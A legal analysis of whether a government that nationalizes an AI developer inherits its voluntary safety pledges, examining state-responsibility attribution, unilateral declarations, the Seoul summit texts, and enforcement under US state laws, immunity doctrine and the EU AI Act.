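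Under article 4, the conduct of any state organ counts as the state's, whatever the organ's function or rank. If a laboratory became part of a defence ministry, all its releases, including commercial ones, would be acts of the state. The government could not avoid this by giving the laboratory its own accounts and legal personality, or by denying that it was an organ when in practice it acted as one. Article 7 extends the rule to official acts that exceed an organ's authority, so the state would be responsible even for a release that ministers had forbidden.

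Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but have a legal power to exercise governmental authority, regardless of how large a share the state owns. The Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers, which acts for the state when it uses those powers but not when it sells tickets. Similarly, a developer with a statutory power to inspect its competitors' models would act for the state during an inspection, but not when it sold chatbot subscriptions.

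Article 8 covers anyone who acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. In 1986 the ICJ held that heavy American funding of the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, did not make everything they did an act of the United States. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the contras committed abuses. A government would therefore not be responsible for a developer's releases just because it paid for the developer's computers, but it would be responsible for a release it ordered.

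The International Law Commission applies the same approach to state-owned companies. International law generally treats them as separate from their owner, unless the company is a device for fraud or evasion. When Iran's national oil company seized property, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran, because there was no proof that the state had used its ownership to direct the seizure. In other cases, the tribunal attributed a company's conduct to Iran where there was evidence that the state had used its ownership or control to get a particular result.

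The four forms of takeover would therefore have different results.

| Form of takeover | Likely status of the developer | Releases that count as the state's |
|---|---|---|
| Share purchase | Separate state-owned company | Those the government orders or directs, or that use governmental powers |
| Transfer to a public corporation | Separate body, unless it acts as a state organ in practice | As for a share purchase, or all of them if it is an organ |
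| Temporary operation | Private company under officials' direction | Those the officials direct |
| Conversion into a department | State organ | All of them |

### Attribution transfers conduct, not obligations

Under article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations, so a complaining state must prove both. A state breaches an obligation when its act does not conform to what the obligation requires of it (article 12), and the obligation must already bind the state when the act occurs (article 13). Such an obligation can come from a treaty, customary law or the state's own declaration, among other sources, but the attribution rules do not create one.

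A state that nationalizes an AI developer does not break the developer's earlier safety pledge by acting against it, because the state never made that pledge. This is true even if the developer's conduct counts as the state's. For example, an embassy driver may have promised his family never to drive at night. If he injures a pedestrian while driving the ambassador home one night, his driving is the state's conduct and the state may have to answer for it, but the state has not broken a promise to his family.

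The International Law Commission distinguishes attributing conduct to a state from having the power to make commitments for it. Heads of government and foreign ministers have that power because of their office. A police officer who mistreats a foreigner can put the state in breach of a treaty, but has no authority to sign a treaty for the state. The executives who agreed to the Seoul commitments for private companies in May 2024 had no authority to commit a government, and a later takeover would not give it to them retroactively. Attribution normally depends on a body's status when it acts.

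Article 11 allows an exception to that timing. Private conduct becomes the state's own to the extent that the state acknowledges and adopts it. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader, announced that the occupation would continue, and other Iranian authorities complied. The ICJ held that this decision turned the continuing detention of the hostages into an act of the Iranian state.

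Adoption can also apply retroactively. In the Lighthouses arbitration of 1956, a tribunal held Greece liable for breaching a concession agreement. Crete had begun the breach while it was an autonomous part of the Ottoman Empire, and Greece endorsed and continued the breach after acquiring the island.

A government could adopt a developer's past conduct in the same way, for example by accepting responsibility for a model the company released before the takeover. General approval of the company would not be enough. Clear adoption would make the release the state's act, but the act would be wrongful only if it breached the state's own obligations. Iran already had treaty obligations to protect the embassy and its staff. Greece had obligations to holders of Ottoman concessions under a protocol to the 1923 peace settlement with Turkey. No state has a comparable treaty obligation to keep AI models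 below a company's thresholds.

If the government instead adopted the company's signing as its own act, it would take on only voluntary commitments, because that is what the company signed. If the government also declared itself bound, it would be making a new promise of its own.

Adopting a company's conduct can still put a state in a worse legal position than the company was in. International law mostly does not regulate private companies, so conduct that broke no international rule when a developer did it might break one if the state adopted or continued it. For instance, if a developer had been helping a client break into a foreign ministry's computers, a government that continued the work after a takeover could be violating the foreign country's sovereignty.

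The distinction between conduct and obligations also applies to contracts. If a ministry that had taken over a developer broke a safety contract with a foreign bank, the breach would be an act of the state. But according to the International Law Commission, a state does not breach international law merely by breaching a contract. To bring a claim under international law, the bank's government would need something more, such as proof that the state's courts had denied the bank justice.

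### Why an agreement with a company is not a treaty

Britain tried to show that an agreement with a company was also an agreement between governments. In November 1932 Iran cancelled an oil concession held by the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, a British firm later renamed Anglo-Iranian. Britain took the dispute to the Council of the League of Nations, the predecessor of the UN. The Council's mediation led to a new concession contract between Iran and the company in April 1933. When Iran nationalized its oil industry in 1951, Britain sued at the ICJ.

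In the *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case* (1952), the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to five that it had no jurisdiction over Britain's claim against Iran. Iran had accepted the Court's jurisdiction only for disputes about treaties or conventions that it had accepted after September 1932. Britain therefore argued that Iran's 1933 contract with the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company had a "double character", as both a contract with the company and a treaty with Britain. The Court rejected this argument and described the document as "nothing more than a concessionary contract between a government and a foreign corporation". Britain was not a party to it, and Iran owed Britain nothing under it. The Court's British president, Sir Arnold McNair, agreed that the Court had no jurisdiction.

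The League's involvement did not change the result. Iran's only promise to Britain during the mediation was to negotiate with the company, which it had done. The League Council had received a report of the contract and kept the text in its records, but this did not make the contract's terms binding between the two governments.

A state that tried to enforce the Seoul commitments as a treaty would have a weaker case than Britain had against Iran, because Iran had signed the oil contract, whereas only organisations agreed to the commitments. The British and Korean governments announced the list of names, much as the League Council recorded the concession. Governments that wanted to speak for themselves at Seoul did so in other documents, including a declaration agreed the same day by leaders from ten countries and the European Union, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration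 by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China and the United Arab Emirates, home to five of the twenty organisations that made the commitments, did not join that declaration.

The commitments also distinguish between a company's promises and a government's. In AGORA's copy, undertaking II says that companies' thresholds should align with relevant international agreements "to which their home governments are party". This assumes that a government's obligations come from its own agreements and that a company has to take account of them.

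A government does not become a party to a text without agreeing to it, however important the subject. The Court treated the oil concession as a private matter and contrasted it with an earlier dispute over customs zones, which directly concerned two governments. A lawyer for the complaining state could use that contrast, since the risk of an AI catastrophe also concerns governments. But the two governments in the customs dispute, France and Switzerland, were both parties to it as states.

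Because of the way Iran had accepted its jurisdiction, the International Court of Justice ruled only that no relevant treaty or convention existed. It did not decide whether the nationalization was lawful, or whether a state could bind itself by other means.

### Where the argument fails

The case for holding the state to the pledge can be set out in six steps:

1. The developer promised in 2024 not to deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below its thresholds.
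2. The state has since made the developer a state organ.
3. A state organ's conduct is the state's conduct.
4. A promise that a company made before it became a state organ is an international obligation of the state.
5. The organ has now deployed a model whose risks exceed the thresholds.
6. The state has therefore breached an international obligation.

Step 4 is false. The rule in step 3, that an organ's conduct is the state's conduct, establishes that the state deployed the model, but not that the state had promised anyone it wouldn't. To repair the argument, the complaining state would have to find a treaty, a customary rule or a declaration by the deploying state that forbade the deployment.

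### A release that harms another country

Suppose Britain has made Tarn, the imaginary developer from earlier examples, part of a government department. Ministers release a model that exceeds the cyberattack threshold in version five of Tarn's framework, and criminals use it to shut down hospitals in the Netherlands for a week. The release is Britain's act under article 4. If the Dutch government claims only that Britain broke version five, the claim fails at step 4.

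The Netherlands would do better to rely on a state's duty to prevent serious harm to other countries. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter that had damaged land in the American state of Washington. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters. The ICJ held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, that the mines were there and did not warn other states. Neither ruling required a finding that the state itself had caused the harm.

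Britain would therefore have had the same duty while Tarn was private. The takeover would make a breach easier to prove, because the department that received the test results would also have decided to release the model.

The duty is one of due diligence. A state must take the precautions a careful government would take in the circumstances, but it need not guarantee that no harm will occur. Version five would be useful evidence even though it does not bind Britain. The threshold and the test results would help show that ministers knew of the danger, and the safeguards listed in the framework would show what precautions were available. Britain could reply that Tarn had set itself a stricter standard than the law requires, or that the criminals could have done the same damage with another country's model.

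It is less certain that the duty covers this kind of harm. The Commission's separate articles on preventing transboundary harm, also completed in 2001, cover only activities that cause harm through their physical consequences, such as pollution. In 2019 the Dutch government took the position that due diligence is a legal obligation in cyberspace, but in 2021 the British government said that state practice had not yet established a specific rule to that effect. The two governments would therefore be arguing about the law as well as the facts. Fedorov and colleagues report that the Commission had due diligence on its agenda in the summer of 2026.

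Even a successful claim under the duty to prevent harm would protect the Netherlands less than undertaking IV would if it bound Britain. Under article 2, a state can commit a wrongful act without causing damage, unless the obligation makes damage part of the breach. If undertaking IV were binding, the release alone would be a breach, and the Netherlands could demand that Britain withdraw the model before anyone misused it. Under the duty to prevent harm, the Netherlands would usually have to wait until the hospitals had shut down and then claim reparation.

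## How a state could bind itself to the pledge by declaration

A state can bind itself under international law by making a public promise, known as a unilateral declaration, even if it signs no treaty and gets nothing in return. If Britain took over Tarn and then promised other countries that it would follow undertaking IV, the promise would be Britain's own, and it would no longer matter that Tarn's had been voluntary. But courts have rarely found that a state made such a promise, and in the leading case the state never said that it was making one.

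### The French nuclear tests

In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice to stop it from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and did not take part. The following year, while the cases were pending, French officials began telling the public that the tests would move underground.

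The International Court of Justice (1974) listed these statements in its judgment, and some were much firmer than others. On 8 June the French president's office announced that France would be "in a position" to move to underground explosions after that summer's series. Two days later the French embassy in Wellington told New Zealand that the coming atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". On 25 July President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing told a press conference he had made it clear that this round would be the last. In October the defence minister said there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. When reporters remarked that he had dropped the embassy's qualification, he confirmed that he had.

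Australia did not think this was enough. In September its attorney-general told the Senate that France had given Australia no legal protection against a change of mind. In December the Court held by nine votes to six that Australia already had what it had asked for, because France was now legally obliged to hold no more atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. The Court reasoned that France had announced to the whole world that it would stop, and had to expect other states to rely on this. It therefore ended the case without deciding whether the tests had been lawful.

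According to the judgment, whether a declaration binds a state depends on whether the state intends to be bound. The state does not have to put the promise in writing, address it to a particular country or wait for anyone to accept it. The judges read the statements of the French president and his ministers as a whole, so they treated the firmer ones as overriding the qualification in the embassy's note. They also concluded that France had not kept "an arbitrary power of reconsideration", although no French official had discussed whether the decision could be reversed.

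De Castro (1974) objected to this conclusion in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge de Castro*. He agreed that the Court should take the statements into account, but argued that announcing a policy is different from promising never to change it. France had always denied that it had any legal duty to stop testing. De Castro thought France regarded testing as a matter of national defence and its own statements as political, and he saw no sign that it wanted an obligation as strong as a treaty.

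Rubin (1977), in *The International Legal Effects of Unilateral Declarations*, found that only six of the fifteen judges had supported the paragraphs stating the rule. Three members of the majority had not endorsed the reasoning, and five of the dissenters had declined to take a position because nobody had argued the point in court.

Franck (1975), in *Word Made Law*, defended the decision. He thought that states with nuclear weapons needed to be able to trust one another's solemn statements, and that a court should ask whether other states could reasonably have understood the words as a commitment. But he was uneasy that the Court had not required anyone to rely on the promise, since Australia had openly refused to. If a promise binds a state as soon as the state makes it, it is hard to say when the state may withdraw it, even before anyone has acted on it.

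The Court has kept the 1974 rule, but its later decisions are closer to de Castro's caution than to Franck's test. It has also read the French promise narrowly. In 1995 France announced a new series of underground tests, and New Zealand asked the Court to reopen its case. The Court refused by twelve votes to three because its earlier judgment concerned only atmospheric tests.

### The 2006 principles

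After about a decade of work on the subject, the UN's International Law Commission produced its *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006). The ten principles draw heavily on the French case, and the UN General Assembly took note of them that December. They are not a treaty, but a court would probably start from them. Five of the ten would determine whether a government had taken on an AI pledge.

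| Principle | Rule | Application to an AI pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A public declaration can create a legal obligation if it shows that the state wants to be bound. | A government can praise a developer's framework without promising to follow it. |
| 3 | The effect depends on the content, the circumstances and how others reacted. | It matters whether other governments treated the statement as a promise. |
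| 4 | The speaker needs authority. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have it automatically, and a state may authorise others in their own fields. | A laboratory's managers do not have it merely because they work for the state. |
| 7 | The declaration must be clear and specific, and any doubt about its scope leads to a narrow reading. | "We take safety seriously" creates no obligation. |
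| 10 | The state cannot revoke the obligation arbitrarily. Relevant factors are the declaration's own terms, other states' reliance and any fundamental change of circumstances. | A government that wants an exit should write one into the promise. |

The Commission illustrates the question of authority with a note that Colombia's foreign minister sent in 1952 about Venezuela's sovereignty over the Los Monjes islands. Under Colombian law, the minister had no power to make such a commitment and the note was void, but Colombia did not dispute its validity internationally. A prime minister's promise about AI might likewise bind a country whose parliament had never approved it.

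In April 1995 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all nuclear powers, gave assurances about nuclear weapons to countries without them. Those countries doubted that the assurances were legally binding, and their reaction counted against treating them as binding. The Commission thought the wording of the assurances justified the doubts.

The closest precedent for a state taking over an AI company is Egypt's declaration on how it would run the Suez Canal, whose operating company it had nationalized in July 1956. The declaration, issued on 24 April 1957, guaranteed free passage under an 1888 convention, limited toll increases and provided for arbitration of some complaints. Rubin notes that Egypt also registered the declaration with the UN, which printed it in its treaty series. The Commission treats the declaration as a promise to the entire international community.

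France took a different view in 1957, telling the Security Council that Egypt could amend or annul the declaration on its own, just as it had issued it. France's view would be wrong under principle 10, but it shows why a government that means to bind itself should say so expressly. A state that nationalized an AI laboratory could copy Egypt's method, replacing the rules on passage and tolls with a threshold and a testing procedure.

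### Statements that did not bind

In April 1975, a regional commission was mediating a border dispute between Mali and Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso. Mali's president told an interviewer that month that Mali would comply even if the commission decided that the frontier ran through Bamako, Mali's capital. Burkina Faso later argued that this remark had committed Mali to the commission's proposals. Mali called it "a witticism of the kind regularly uttered at press conferences".

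The International Court of Justice (1986) sided with Mali on this point and said that judges should be especially cautious about a declaration addressed to nobody in particular. It explained that France could commit itself only through a unilateral statement, because it could hardly have negotiated a settlement with Australia and New Zealand without weakening its claim that the tests were lawful. Mali and its neighbour, by contrast, could have signed an agreement. A government that has taken over an AI developer can usually sign one too, and a court would want to know why it had not.

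The International Court of Justice's *Armed Activities (Judgment)* (2006) shows how specific a promise has to be. The Democratic Republic of the Congo tried to sue Rwanda under the Genocide Convention, but Rwanda had joined the convention with a reservation that kept such disputes out of the Court. In March 2005 Rwanda's justice minister told a UN human rights body that "past reservations not yet withdrawn" would shortly be withdrawn. The Congo argued that this statement covered the reservation blocking its case.

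The Court did not rule out that a justice minister could bind Rwanda on a subject within the ministry's field. But the minister had not named the Genocide Convention or given a date, and was presenting Rwanda's general policy on human rights. The Court concluded that the statement was at most a very general declaration of intent.

In *Bolivia v Chile* (2018), Bolivia, which had lost its coast to Chile in a war that began in 1879, asked the Court to declare that Chile had to negotiate over giving it sovereign access to the Pacific. Over decades, Chilean officials had repeatedly said that they were willing to discuss the subject and look for a solution. The Court held by twelve votes to three that being willing to negotiate is not the same as accepting a duty to do so. A minister who says that the government is "ready to work within" a developer's thresholds would likewise be expressing willingness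 without accepting a duty.

The judges also rejected Bolivia's argument that it had acquired a legitimate expectation, because general international law has no rule that such an expectation creates an obligation. A state therefore cannot use the doctrine against another state as Pamela Coughlan did against an English health authority. Combining Bolivia's legal arguments did not help either, since none of them established an obligation on its own.

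### Five acts after a takeover

Suppose Britain has made Tarn part of a government department, and version five of Tarn's framework, with its cyberattack threshold, is still current. Each of the following acts might look to an outsider like Britain's acceptance of the pledge.

Tarn's director gives a speech reaffirming version five. The speech does not bind Britain. A release that the director approved would be an act of the state, but under principle 4 someone who runs a laboratory cannot make international promises for the country without authorisation. The speech also reaffirms a document that Tarn has always been free to revise. A formal note from the foreign secretary making the same promise to other governments could bind Britain.

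Instead, version five might stay on Tarn's website while ministers say nothing. The Guiding Principles apply only to formal declarations, although the Commission accepts in their preamble that silence can bind a state if others reasonably rely on it. In the 1962 Temple of Preah Vihear case, the Court held Thailand to a map that placed a disputed temple in Cambodia, because Thailand had gone decades without objecting. But Thailand had received that map from the French authorities, who then ruled Cambodia, and would have been expected to object if it disagreed. Ministers would not be expected to respond to a web page left over from a private company.

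Silence therefore does not bind Britain either, even if it could help show that Britain had adopted Tarn's past conduct. The Netherlands would have a stronger argument if its government told Britain in a letter that it was connecting its hospitals to Tarn's models because of version five, and Britain did not reply. The Netherlands would still have to show that the letter called for a reply.

A technology minister's statement to parliament that "all of Tarn's commitments will be honoured" is harder to dismiss. AI is within the minister's field, and the Court's remarks about Rwanda's justice minister suggest that such a person could bind the state. Speaking to a domestic audience does not rule this out, since France made some of its most important statements to journalists. The main problem is the wording, which is as vague as "past reservations". "All of Tarn's commitments" could include the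 Seoul text, version five, the bank contract or Tarn's debts. If the minister meant the Seoul commitments, the government could honour them and still revise its approach and publish its reasons.

The statement probably does not bind Britain internationally. It could matter more in an English court, where it might support a claim of legitimate expectation, though its vagueness would be a problem there too. Later, more precise statements might help to bind Britain. The Commission notes that a series of declarations can create an obligation even if none of them would alone. If the foreign secretary told the UN a month later that Britain would not release any model above version five's cyberattack threshold, a court could read the two statements together.

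Suppose the prime minister tells other governments, "The United Kingdom undertakes not to deploy any model that exceeds the cyberattack threshold in version five." This statement would probably bind Britain, and it is the only one of the five that would. The office gives the prime minister authority to commit the state. The promise is public, has identifiable recipients, and forbids a particular act. It also uses "undertakes," a word that governments use in treaties.

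Britain could still argue that it meant only to announce a policy, and that it would have signed a treaty if it had wanted an obligation. The Court's reasoning about Mali supports this. Britain could add, as de Castro did for France, that no government lightly gives up control over its defence. But the French promise also concerned defence, and it bound France. The prime minister could best avoid this argument by saying that the promise is legally binding and, as Egypt did, registering it with the UN.

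Even a binding promise of this kind would be narrower than undertaking IV. A court would read "deploy" narrowly, as the International Court of Justice did in 1995 with France's promise about atmospheric tests, so Britain could probably still train the model and perhaps use it inside the department. Like a contract, the promise would also have to name a fixed version of the framework, which this one does.

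Britain could withdraw the promise, but it would be difficult. Under principle 10, it could withdraw on whatever terms it had included, such as a year's notice. Without such terms, its case for withdrawing would be weaker if another country had held back its own model in reliance on the promise. Britain could also plead a fundamental change of circumstances, but the rule is strict and generally requires a change that nobody foresaw. A rival state's release of a more capable model might not qualify, because AI companies have discussed that possibility in their own frameworks for years.

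Finally, Britain might join a summit communiqué in which leaders "welcome" Tarn's pledge. This would not bind Britain, because to welcome a promise is to approve of what somebody else has done. In a joint declaration in July 1975, the presidents of Mali and Upper Volta "welcome[d]" the mediators' results and said they would try to go beyond them, but the International Court of Justice found that the two countries had not agreed to accept those results as binding.

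A communiqué with stronger wording could be binding, because a document's form does not determine whether it binds a state. In a dispute between Qatar and Bahrain, the Court held in 1994 that the minutes of a meeting were an international agreement. Bahrain's foreign minister said that he had only meant to record a political understanding, but he had signed minutes that listed specific commitments.

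### What governments promised at Seoul

Governments issued two main documents of their own at Seoul. Leaders issued the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024, and ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued the Seoul Ministerial Statement the next day. The United Arab Emirates joined the Statement but not the Declaration. China took part in the discussions, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not include it in its list of countries.

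In the Declaration, as published by the Australian Government, the leaders recognised the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop frontier AI and said that they "note the Frontier AI Safety Commitments". Noting a document is weaker than welcoming it, and the leaders did use "welcome" elsewhere in the Declaration, for instance about updated AI principles from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. They may have chosen "note" for reasons unrelated to legal caution, but the word makes it very hard to argue that they had taken on the companies' promises.

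The Ministerial Statement has more about safety. Ministers recognised that frontier models could pose severe risks if they helped people outside governments to acquire chemical or biological weapons, or escaped human oversight, and that governments had a role in setting up frameworks to manage such risks. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which the risks would be severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit in France. The UK government's headline was that 27 nations "commit to work together on severe AI risks", although the ministers' own word was "plan".

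In the safety part of the statement, ministers mostly "recognise", "acknowledge", "encourage" and "plan". They say they are "committed" only in the parts about innovation and inclusivity, on subjects like access to AI resources and education. Neither text has a clause on ratification, entry into force, withdrawal or disputes, though treaties often do. The Declaration also calls the countries "participants", the word the British government prefers in documents it does not mean to be binding, whereas it uses "parties" in treaties.

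Both texts are therefore best understood as political commitments, which are public promises that states make without intending to be legally bound. The International Law Commission has been studying such documents since 2023 under the title "non-legally binding international agreements", with the French lawyer Mathias Forteau as its special rapporteur. The project covers how to distinguish these documents from treaties and what legal effects they may still have. The title is contentious because some governments prefer to reserve the word "agreement" for binding texts.

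Even if a court treated the Ministerial Statement as binding, the statement would do little to stop a government from releasing a dangerous model, because ministers planned to identify thresholds but did not promise to keep their own models below them. In the UK government's announcement, Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that companies would set levels of risk beyond which they would not release models, while countries would work together to decide where risks became severe. The Paris summit of February 2025 ended without agreed thresholds.

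The ministers' promises would fit a nationalized laboratory especially badly, because the frameworks they described were for "commercially or publicly available" models. A model that a government built for its own use and never sold or published would fall outside that description.

Political commitments can still affect a legal dispute indirectly, as evidence of what a state knew. In the Dutch claim over the hospitals, the Ministerial Statement would be only general evidence of what Britain knew about cyberattacks, because the ministers wrote mainly about weapons and loss of control. If a released model instead helped a terrorist group make a biological weapon, Britain would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable, because its minister had acknowledged that risk in May 2024.

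## Who can enforce the pledge once the developer is a government body

A private developer that ignores its own safety framework may have to answer to a state attorney general, a European regulator, its investors or its own staff. None of them has to prove that the pledge is a contract, because each relies on a separate law. But legislators wrote most of those laws with private companies in mind, and the laws could stop applying to the developer after a takeover.

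### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns part of a voluntary pledge into a legal duty. The act (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a "large frontier developer" to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. Such a developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. It may change its framework but must publish and justify any material change within 30 days, and it must not mislead the public about whether it follows the framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation.

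New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an amendment in March 2026 cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

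Both laws define a developer as a "person". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final text, defines a person by listing companies, corporations and several other forms, ending with "any other nongovernmental organization". The word "other" implies that everything on the list is nongovernmental, which would leave out a federal department. A company whose shares the government had bought would be a harder case, since it would still be a corporation.

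The chapter on AI developers that SB 53 added to California law does not define "person". In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that public school districts were not persons under the state's law against defrauding the government, but that the private corporations running charter schools were. By analogy, SB 53 might continue to apply to a state-owned company but not to a government department.

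A takeover could also exempt a developer from these laws through the revenue test. If the new owner stopped selling the models and kept them for government use, the developer's revenue could fall below $500 million. The following year, the laws would no longer require it to follow its own framework.

Both states also exclude the federal government's "lawful activity" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. The federal government could therefore displace part of the California law by contract, without taking over the developer. New York exempted its own Empire AI research consortium.

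New York requires a large developer to file a statement identifying its main owners and to renew it when a frontier model changes hands, so a takeover would trigger a new filing. The filing would identify the new owner but would not limit what that owner did with the model.

### The railroads under federal control

Even if a state law covered a federal laboratory, the state might be unable to penalise it. The US Supreme Court dealt with this problem in cases about wartime federal control of the railroads.

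In July 1918, while the Missouri Pacific Railroad was under federal control, it dismissed a worker named Ault in Arkansas and did not pay the $50 it owed him. Arkansas law gave a railroad seven days to pay a dismissed worker, after which his daily wage continued as a penalty until it paid. A jury awarded Ault the $50 and a penalty of $390, which was 156 days' pay at $2.50 a day. The Arkansas courts held both the company and the Director General of Railroads, the federal official in charge, liable for the full amount.

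In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Missouri Pacific Railroad Company v. Ault* (1921), Justice Louis Brandeis held that the company owed Ault nothing because it had no control over the railroad at the time. The government owed him the $50 but not the penalty. Congress had agreed that the railroads would obey state and federal law and that people harmed by the government could sue it for "compensation, not punishment". It had not agreed to let a state fine the federal government.

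A shipper in North Carolina had won $21 from another railroad company as a state penalty for a late delivery in 1918. In *Norfolk-Southern Railroad Company v. Owens* (1921), decided on the same day as Ault, the U.S. Supreme Court held that this company was not liable either. Nobody had to pay such a penalty, because the companies had not been running the railroads and the government had not consented to be punished.

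California's SB 53 would be hard to enforce under these rulings. Ault recovered his wages because they were money he had lost, but SB 53 imposes only a penalty for a broken framework and compensates nobody. A federal operator could refuse to pay the penalty, and a company that still owned the models could argue that it no longer controlled them. California would have a stronger case over violations from before the takeover, since the Court said that earlier claims could proceed against the companies.

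The Director General called it "futile" to fine the government and ordered punishment for the individuals responsible for wilful violations. Brandeis thought this more effective than fines. An AI laboratory under federal control could adopt the same rule, but it would work poorly against a release that ministers or the president had ordered, because the responsible official's superiors would decide the punishment.

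A second dispute was over whether the states could still regulate the railroads. In May 1918 the Director General set new rates for the whole country, including for journeys within a single state. North Dakota's courts ordered him to charge the lower rates on file with the state's utilities commission, and 37 states supported North Dakota. Congress had preserved the states' "lawful police regulations", and North Dakota argued that these included its control of rates.

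The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Northern Pacific Railway Company v. North Dakota* (1919). Congress had used its war power to give the federal government complete control of the railroads, and that control overrode conflicting state rules. But the federal government's lawyers had told the Court that "police regulations" meant rules on subjects such as safety and health. On that reading, if Congress included a similar clause, a state AI safety law would be more likely than a rate schedule to survive a takeover. Even then, under *Ault*, California probably could not collect a penalty unless Congress also allowed that.

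### Immunity today

The modern form of this protection is intergovernmental immunity. A state may not regulate the federal government directly, or discriminate against it or its contractors, unless Congress clearly consents. The doctrine goes back to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing a federal bank.

Courts read Congress's consent to state regulation of federal facilities narrowly. The Clean Air Act obliged federal facilities to meet state requirements on air pollution, but in *Hancock v. Train* (1976) the Supreme Court held that Kentucky could not make them obtain state permits. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), it held that Congress had not consented to state fines for past pollution at a federal uranium plant. Congress changed the law after each decision, requiring federal facilities to obtain state air permits from 1977 and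 allowing states to fine them over hazardous waste from 1992. Congress could pass similar laws for nationalized AI laboratories, but an administration that had just nationalized one might not ask for them.

Even if the company still existed after a takeover, it might not be subject to penalties. The law that let a federal agency run Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac exempts the agency from penalties and fines while it acts as conservator. In 2013 a federal court in Illinois relied on that law when it ruled that Chicago could not enforce its vacant-building ordinance against the agency.

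The government might instead own the laboratory and hire a company to run it, as it does with several nuclear weapons laboratories. States can usually apply general laws to federal contractors. But in *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), a federal appeals court found that California probably could not apply its ban on private detention centres to a company holding immigrants for the federal government, because the ban would override a federal decision. A state rule that blocked a model the Pentagon had ordered would face the same objection.

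The government's immunity does not always protect individual officials from prosecution. In 1989 a jury convicted three civilian engineers at an Army weapons centre in Maryland of crimes involving hazardous waste, and an appeals court rejected their claim to share the government's immunity. But Congress had made their conduct a crime, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act makes it a crime to violate a safety framework.

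In Britain, similarly, a statute binds the Crown, which includes government departments, only if it does so expressly or by necessary implication. Paul Black, a prisoner, tried to have the ban on smoking in enclosed workplaces enforced in his state-run prison, but the UK Supreme Court held in 2017 that the ban did not bind the Crown. A British AI safety law would need to name the Crown to be sure of covering a laboratory inside a ministry.

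### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) expressly covers government developers, because a provider can be any "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that develops a general-purpose AI model and places it on the EU market. If the US government nationalized OpenAI and continued to sell ChatGPT in Europe, OpenAI would be a provider whether it was a company or a government department.

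Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and can show compliance by following a 2025 code of practice. The code calls for a safety framework much like the ones the companies promised at Seoul. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), based mainly on the code, requires the developer to give independent evaluators its most capable models, including versions with minimal safeguards. The developer can skip this step for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

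Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A government department has no turnover in the ordinary sense, so its maximum fine would probably be €15 million. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the European market. Such an order may matter more than a fine, because a foreign government could claim immunity from the fine but would still want access to European customers.

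The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. A government could therefore keep its most dangerous model outside the Act by reserving it for its armed forces. If it also sold a version to European businesses, the Act would apply to that version.

### Deception, investors and shareholders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against a company that deceives consumers, including by breaking a published promise. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier order about its privacy promises. A developer that advertised its safety framework while secretly ignoring it could face a similar case, although the FTC would have to show that the deception mattered to consumers. State attorneys general have comparable powers. Neither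 they nor the FTC could easily use deception law against a developer that openly weakened its framework.

The FTC's power covers "persons, partnerships, or corporations". A state-owned company that sold chatbots would probably still count as a corporation, but a government department probably would not. In 1990 a federal appeals court held that a state acting as a sovereign is not a "person" under the FTC's statute, and in 2004 the Supreme Court held that the US Postal Service was not a separate "person" under antitrust law. Two years later Congress partly reversed the second ruling by applying the competition rules, but not the rules on deception, to postal services that compete with private firms. A president who controlled the laboratory would also nominate the FTC's members.

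Investors can sue a company if false statements about its safety practices inflated its share price. Such suits can work even when a state controls the company. Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, agreed in 2018 to pay $2.95 billion to investors who had accused it of hiding corruption. But Petrobras had private shareholders. If a government bought every share in an AI developer, only the developer's bondholders could bring new claims of this kind, and they would care more about repayment than about the pledge's safety thresholds.

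Private shareholders can vote against directors or, in some cases, sue them. Delaware law lets investors who own at least 2% of a public benefit corporation's shares sue to enforce the directors' duty to weigh its public purpose. If a government owned all the shares, it would be the only shareholder who could bring such a case, and it would be suing directors it had chosen.

### Employees and outside evaluators

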